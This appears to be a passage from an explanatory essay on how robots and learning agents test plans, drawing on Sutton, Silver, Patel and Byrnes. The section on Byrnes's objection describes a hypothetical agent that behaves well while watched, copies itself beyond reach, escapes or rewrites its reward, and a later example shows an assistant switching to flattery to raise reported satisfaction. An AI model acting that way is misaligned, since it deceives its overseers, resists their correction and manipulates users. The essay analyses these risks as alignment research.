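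This works without identifying height as a relevant factor. But the arm has to reach over about 25 tall boxes and fail about 20 times, and each low box it moves counts as 20 attempts, so small chance differences change the estimate a lot. If a safety limit rules a plan out completely, the plan's probability is zero and the formula gives no estimate. The agent then has only a model's prediction of what the plan would have done.

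### Failures too rare to see

Suppose the arm picks up 300 cups and drops none. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 1%, so 300 flawless trials are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 1%, or about one dropped cup a day for an arm that picks up 100 a day.

After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that a robot arm drops fewer than one cup in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 500 hours at one trial a minute. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

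The limit is a worst case that the evidence can't exclude, and the true failure rate may be far lower. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of dropping the next cup would be 1 in 302. That estimate is reasonable for deciding whether to let the arm carry a mug, but it is less useful when one failure would be a disaster.

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by focusing on conditions likely to cause failure. Suppose cups slip only when they are wet, and 2% of cups are wet. A random set of 300 includes about six wet ones. If the testers wet all 300 and the arm drops none, its failure rate on wet cups is below about 1%, which puts its overall rate below about 0.02%. Random trials would need about 15,000 attempts without a drop to support the same claim. This method depends on knowing what makes cups slip and how common it is, so it doesn't cover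 causes that nobody thought of.

Another option is to measure near misses. If the arm's elbow clears the box by 5 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a bell curve implies a collision chance of about one in 3.5 million. But under that curve, 300 trials would produce fewer than one clearance below 2 cm on average. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the curve is accurate near zero, and the collision estimate depends on that.

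### Effects that come late or out of sight

All of these calculations assume that a failure shows up during the trial. Suppose each grip weakens a cup's handle, and the handle breaks after 100 grips. Gripping each of 300 new cups once would reveal no failures, but in a household that uses the same cup three times a day, the handle would break in about a month.

Waiting longer before judging helps, but it also slows learning. Reinforcement learning has a standard answer, which Sutton described in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. A chess program learns a *value function*, which predicts the final result from the current position. When the program captures a piece, its predicted chance of winning rises, and this increase reinforces the move long before the game ends. The method is *temporal-difference learning*, and its usual update is

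V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s and s′ are the states before and after an action, r is the reward in between, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. Suppose the arm gives a cup a 95% chance of lasting the year. It then feels a spike in the grip force, after which the chance is 75%. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no reward yet, the earlier estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The arm has begun to learn that this kind of grip is bad without waiting a year.

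But to get the figure of 75%, someone must have followed other cups for a year, with records of how hard the arm gripped them. Waiting longer won't help either if no sensor ever registers the damage. A tester could fill a sample of the cups with water to check for cracks, but would again have to suspect cracks first.

### Models that agree on the data

Several models can fit every observation and still disagree about the next one. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*.

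Suppose the arm has pushed many boxes by 10 cm. The light boxes were all blue and moved 10 cm, while the heavy ones were all red and moved 6 cm. A simple model predicts the shortfall as

shortfall = a × heavy + b × red

where "heavy" and "red" are each 1 or 0. Any a and b that add up to 4 cm fit the data perfectly. If weight is the real cause, a is 4 and b is 0, but the data fit a theory about paint just as well. The models differ only over boxes that the arm hasn't pushed, such as a heavy blue one.

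Sutton told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, leads a network to the solution that generalises well. He said that some networks generalise well because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. This slightly overstates the case, because gradient descent does favour some solutions over others. Starting from a = b = 0, it always ends at a = b = 2. But it favours small, evenly spread weights, which has nothing to do with boxes. The trained model therefore predicts a shortfall of 2 cm for a heavy blue box, when the true shortfall is 4 cm.

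An ensemble of models wouldn't give much warning. Each training step changes a and b by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. A model that starts with a = 0.1 and b = −0.1 ends with a = 2.1 and b = 1.9. Five models with small random starting values would all predict a shortfall close to 2 cm, and their agreement would look like confidence.

The best response is to run the trial for which the models' predictions differ most. Pushing a heavy blue box once settles whether paint matters. Other explanations remain possible, such as a rough patch under the heavy boxes, but an agent only has to distinguish between models that would lead it to different plans. This approach fails when the agent can't risk the deciding trial, such as a push at the edge of the table.

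### A world that changes after the test

Suppose someone lays a cloth on the table, and a plan that used to work 95% of the time now works 70% of the time. The arm could raise an alarm whenever at least four of its last 20 attempts failed. Any given set of 20 attempts before the change would have a 1.6% chance of triggering the alarm. Twenty attempts after the change would have an 89% chance, but would include about six failures. A thousand earlier successes on the bare table can't speed up detection, and they may slow it down if the arm averages them in.

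Sutton argues that agents should never stop learning. In 2026, he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build such agents. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia, they base their argument on the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, which they call the *big world hypothesis*. An agent's model is therefore always a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep refitting it to the part of the world it is in. Sutton says a simulation will get some details wrong, such as friction and wear in a robot's motors.

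The hosts objected that some makers of self-driving cars train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had presumably compared the simulation with real roads and repaired it several times, and he asked why the agent shouldn't do that itself. He thus conceded that simulation works if someone keeps correcting it from outcomes, but who should do the correcting remains in dispute.

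Today's networks are poor at this kind of learning. An update from one new example can damage what a network has already learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton says it can be cured by giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly move, and by continually adding units with random weights, so that the network has something new to build on. Javed says that existing models can't switch to these methods and would have to be trained with them from the start.

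Even if the fix works, the agent learns about a change from its consequences. That is acceptable for a change like the tablecloth, but it doesn't help when the first consequence is irreversible.

### Rewards grounded in experience

A complete record could still measure the wrong thing. The person who sent the arm for the cup wants to drink coffee, and "cup in gripper" is only a proxy for that.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose narrowing this gap with *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions. They object to *human prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to, because an agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was good, rather than from an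 expert who rates the recipe.

A single signal would be a poor guide to what people want, so the chapter proposes a reward function that users can adjust. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and returns one number. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback then adjusts how it combines them. The agent maximises the current reward at the lower level of optimisation, while the system changes the reward at the upper level so that the user is more satisfied with the results.

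The chapter gives no formula, but an invented example shows the idea. The reward is thousands of steps plus w times hours of sleep, and w starts at 1. An assistant can suggest a late walk, for 11,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep, or an early night, for 8,000 steps and 8 hours. The walk scores 17 and the early night 16, so the assistant suggests the walk. The user complains of being tired, and the system raises w to 2. The walk now scores 23 and the early night 24, so the assistant suggests the early night.

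Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit. They argue that if an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They also expect learning agents to adapt to broken hardware, and think that the time physical experiments take may limit how fast AI can improve itself. But they acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

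The proposal is a sketch. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that it doesn't explain which observations should become rewards, or which signal should take priority when two conflict. In the fitness case, raising the weight on sleep was a guess, because the complaint could have meant that the walk was too late, too long or too cold.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, argues that the proposal does not solve the alignment problem, the technical problem of choosing a reward function and training environment so that a powerful agent ends up wanting what its designers intended.

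He argues mainly that every available signal is a measurement, and a sufficiently capable planner can raise a measurement in ways nobody wants. An agent rewarded for someone's fitness might do best by forcing that person to exercise. Penalising signs of distress would give the agent a reason to prevent the person from showing them. User feedback only selects among combinations of such signals, so a cleverer way of selecting doesn't help if all of them are dangerous to maximise.

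Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today. When an agent exploits its reward, programmers notice, change the reward and retrain the agent. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction, because the correction is then an obstacle to its goals. The agent could behave well while people are watching and copy itself somewhere they can't reach, so people could see results improve for years without any warning of this.

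He also points out that an agent of this kind chooses plans with its learned value function and receives the true reward only afterwards. The function's estimate can differ from the true reward for a plan the agent has never tried. Normally the next reward corrects the mistake, but that is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward function.

### When feedback can correct a reward

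Suppose an assistant tries to maximise the satisfaction that its user reports. An hour of real help raises the report by 2 points, and an hour of flattery by m points. When m is 1, the assistant helps. If it becomes more persuasive and m rises to 3, it flatters instead, although it is still maximising reported satisfaction. An agent's aims can therefore also be underdetermined, because while m is 1, an assistant that wants to help and one that wants good reports behave identically, and no amount of observation at that stage can distinguish them.

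The example supports Byrnes on the main point. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that human feedback can be seen as the agent's one overall objective, with the other signals serving it. This overall objective is therefore also a measurement that an agent can influence.

Byrnes's argument depends on manipulation bringing the agent more reward than helping does. Designers can partly control this by collecting judgments from people the agent never deals with, or by limiting what it can do. Byrnes gives examples, but no proof, to support his claim that every combination of signals is dangerous. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but says nobody knows what it is.

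So far, robots have provided evidence only for the milder part of the dispute. Training on Robometer's scores made a simulated robot handle the wrong object more often, so optimising a measurement can already produce behaviour that nobody wanted. But the researchers could detect the problem by comparing those scores with the simulator's own signal, and nothing suggests that the robot's policy concealed anything. Silver and Sutton's remedy should work here, since their claim that people can often correct a bad reward is reasonable when the harm is visible and reversible and the agent can't resist the change. But that claim doesn't show that their larger aim is achievable, which is a general AI that users can reliably steer towards whatever they want.

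Byrnes is writing about agents that get almost all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are different, because they get much of their behaviour from human text. Silver is trying to build the kind of agent that worries Byrnes. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Huang and Lin, writing for one of the company's investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will have no pre-training and will learn everything from its own experience.

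### Does prediction need outcomes?

Sutton also doubts that a model trained on text predicts anything about the world. He told Patel that such models "have the ability to predict what a person would say". A language model prompted to say what will happen when the arm pushes a tall box might answer that the box will tip over, because people tend to write that. If the box slides instead, the model's weights don't change. Sutton concludes that the model made no real prediction, since it can't be surprised. He adds that its training has no ground truth, meaning no fact that makes one answer right and another wrong, so what it learns can't count as prior knowledge.

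Patel objected that models do notice mistakes while they work through a problem, and change their approach. In his fuller reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he grants that text training teaches a model what people are likely to say, but thinks this obviously helps the model learn from ground truth later. Models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad learned partly from rewards for correct answers, and he argues that they couldn't have reached that level without first imitating human text.

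A robot that learns only from success learns slowly when it rarely succeeds. Suppose random movements pick up a cup once in 10,000 attempts, and a policy that imitates people does it once in ten. At one attempt a minute, the first robot waits about a week for its first success, and the second about ten minutes. Sutton would answer that an agent learns from everything it senses, not just from the reward, so the first robot could learn a good deal that week about how boxes move. That would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

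Sutton and Patel both cite Go. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none and played better. Sutton takes this as a sign that human knowledge eventually holds systems back. Patel points out that AlphaGo was superhuman anyway, so the human games did no serious harm. Neither interpretation applies easily to robots, because a Go program can play millions of games under exact rules without breaking anything.

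The two positions are closer than the interview suggests. Patel concedes that language models don't keep learning on the job, learn inefficiently and depend on a limited supply of human data. In the Sequoia podcast, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, though people who favour one have tended to neglect the other. Javed says in the same podcast that he doesn't object to pre-training, only to models that stop learning afterwards. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton accepts that systems which test their own output, such as the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code, can make true discoveries.

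Much of the remaining confusion comes from using "prediction" to mean both making a forecast and testing it. Text can supply a forecast because it records what happened when other people pushed boxes, but only the outcome of pushing this box can show whether the forecast holds for it.

### What robot experiments add

Robot experiments give Patel's side some support. The general-purpose model in the LEXP experiments did far better once it had a record of its earlier attempts, although its weights never changed. So a model that began with human data can respond to surprises, at least while it has access to that record, though Sutton would say it hasn't learned anything lasting.

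PlayWorld supports Sutton on a different point, that experience can supply knowledge missing from human data. Its world model learned more about missed grasps from the robot's own play than from human demonstrations. But PlayWorld fine-tuned an existing video model, so the result favours adding experience to prior knowledge over learning from experience alone.

The walking robot that recovered from damage relied on a map of gaits that came from simulation, not from human examples. This suggests that a good starting point matters more than whether it came from people.

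Javed makes one argument against imitation that applies directly to robots. If he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out, because their bodies differ. Robot demonstrations often avoid this problem because a person steers the robot itself, so the recorded commands worked on that body. The argument is stronger against learning from videos of people or from robots of another shape.

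None of these experiments gives the same long period of practice to two identical robots, one starting from human data and the other from nothing. One obstacle is that ordinary robots break. *对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview in Chinese by Jin Yezi (金叶子, 2026), describes a "robot kindergarten" that Sutton's non-profit institute is setting up in Beijing with a local company to develop robots that can survive trial and error for months instead of days. The learning system Sutton would like to put in them isn't ready either. According to Hu Hanyan (胡含嫣, 2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he said in July 2026 that his design for an agent that learns everything from experience can't be built yet.
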